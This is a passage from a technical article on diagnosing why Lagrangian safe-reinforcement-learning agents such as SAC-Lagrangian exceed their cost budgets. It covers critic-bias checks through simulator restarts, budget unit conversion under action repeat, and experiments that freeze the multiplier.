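Other settings can produce results that look like a critic failure. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, Simsir and colleagues found that raising the actor's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the return to about zero. They also note that CAL's published navigation experiments used a fixed layout of hazards, whereas Safety-Gymnasium draws a new one for each episode. Costs are easier for a critic to learn with a fixed layout, so CAL's low costs in those experiments aren't directly comparable with the high costs in Tetteh and Fleming's tests.

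### A diagnosis to run on one's own agent

Before running new experiments, a practitioner should plot lambda, the measured training cost and the critic's average prediction on the same time axis. A lambda that is still rising at the end of training suggests that the multiplier updates too slowly, and swings in lambda that lag behind the cost suggest oscillation. If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, any prediction below 0 or above 1/(1 − γ) must be a critic error. Testing several late checkpoints, each with the policy's mean actions and with sampled actions, is also worthwhile.

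The next step is to compare the critic's predictions with measured discounted costs from the same states. The practitioner saves simulator states from the current policy's own episodes, restarts from each one many times, and averages the discounted cost. At a gamma of 0.99, 500 steps per restart are enough, because later costs count for less than 1%. If the critic's targets drop the prediction at the time limit, the restarts should stop there too. The average error matters when the critic drives the multiplier. The actor needs a separate check, because it relies on predicted differences in cost between actions, and changing the dual signal can't repair errors in those. For this check, the practitioner starts from the same state with two different actions and compares the predicted difference with the measured one. If the return has a standard deviation of 1.1, as for the on-budget policy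 used earlier, measuring that difference to within 0.1 takes about 240 restarts per action.

If the critic's predictions are used to update lambda, they must be in the same units as the budget. If an accurate critic leads to the wrong episode cost only when the units differ, the fault is in the comparison. Action repeat changes the conversion and is easy to overlook. For the two Circle tasks, Simsir and colleagues ran one baseline with each action repeated four times, so an episode had 250 decisions and the converted budget was 9.19 instead of 2.5. Using 2.5 would have held the episode cost near 7. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) avoids conversion in its TD3-Lagrangian baseline by setting the cost discount to 1 and querying the critic at newly sampled initial states.

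To test the critic's effect on lambda directly, the practitioner trains one set of seeds with the critic's average as the dual signal and another with measured episode costs, and changes nothing else. They should divide each excess by its own budget, since the raw excess is about ten times larger for undiscounted costs and would also make lambda move faster. The drop in violation with measured costs is the part that came through the dual signal. If the violation stays the same, it came from somewhere else. Lowering the working budget can't replace this test, because it can hide either a biased signal or a slow multiplier. For example, Tetteh and Fleming found safe policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper when they trained SAC-Lagrangian with budgets of 10 and 5, but this result doesn't identify what had gone wrong at 25.

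The last test is to freeze lambda at several values around its recent average and train a few seeds at each. If one of these values meets the budget at a good return, the actor path works and the problem is in the dual update. If cost falls steadily as lambda rises but return collapses before cost meets the budget, either the task offers no better trade-off or the critic can't tell safe actions from costly ones. The comparison of action differences can show which. If cost stays the same or rises as lambda rises, the actor path is broken.
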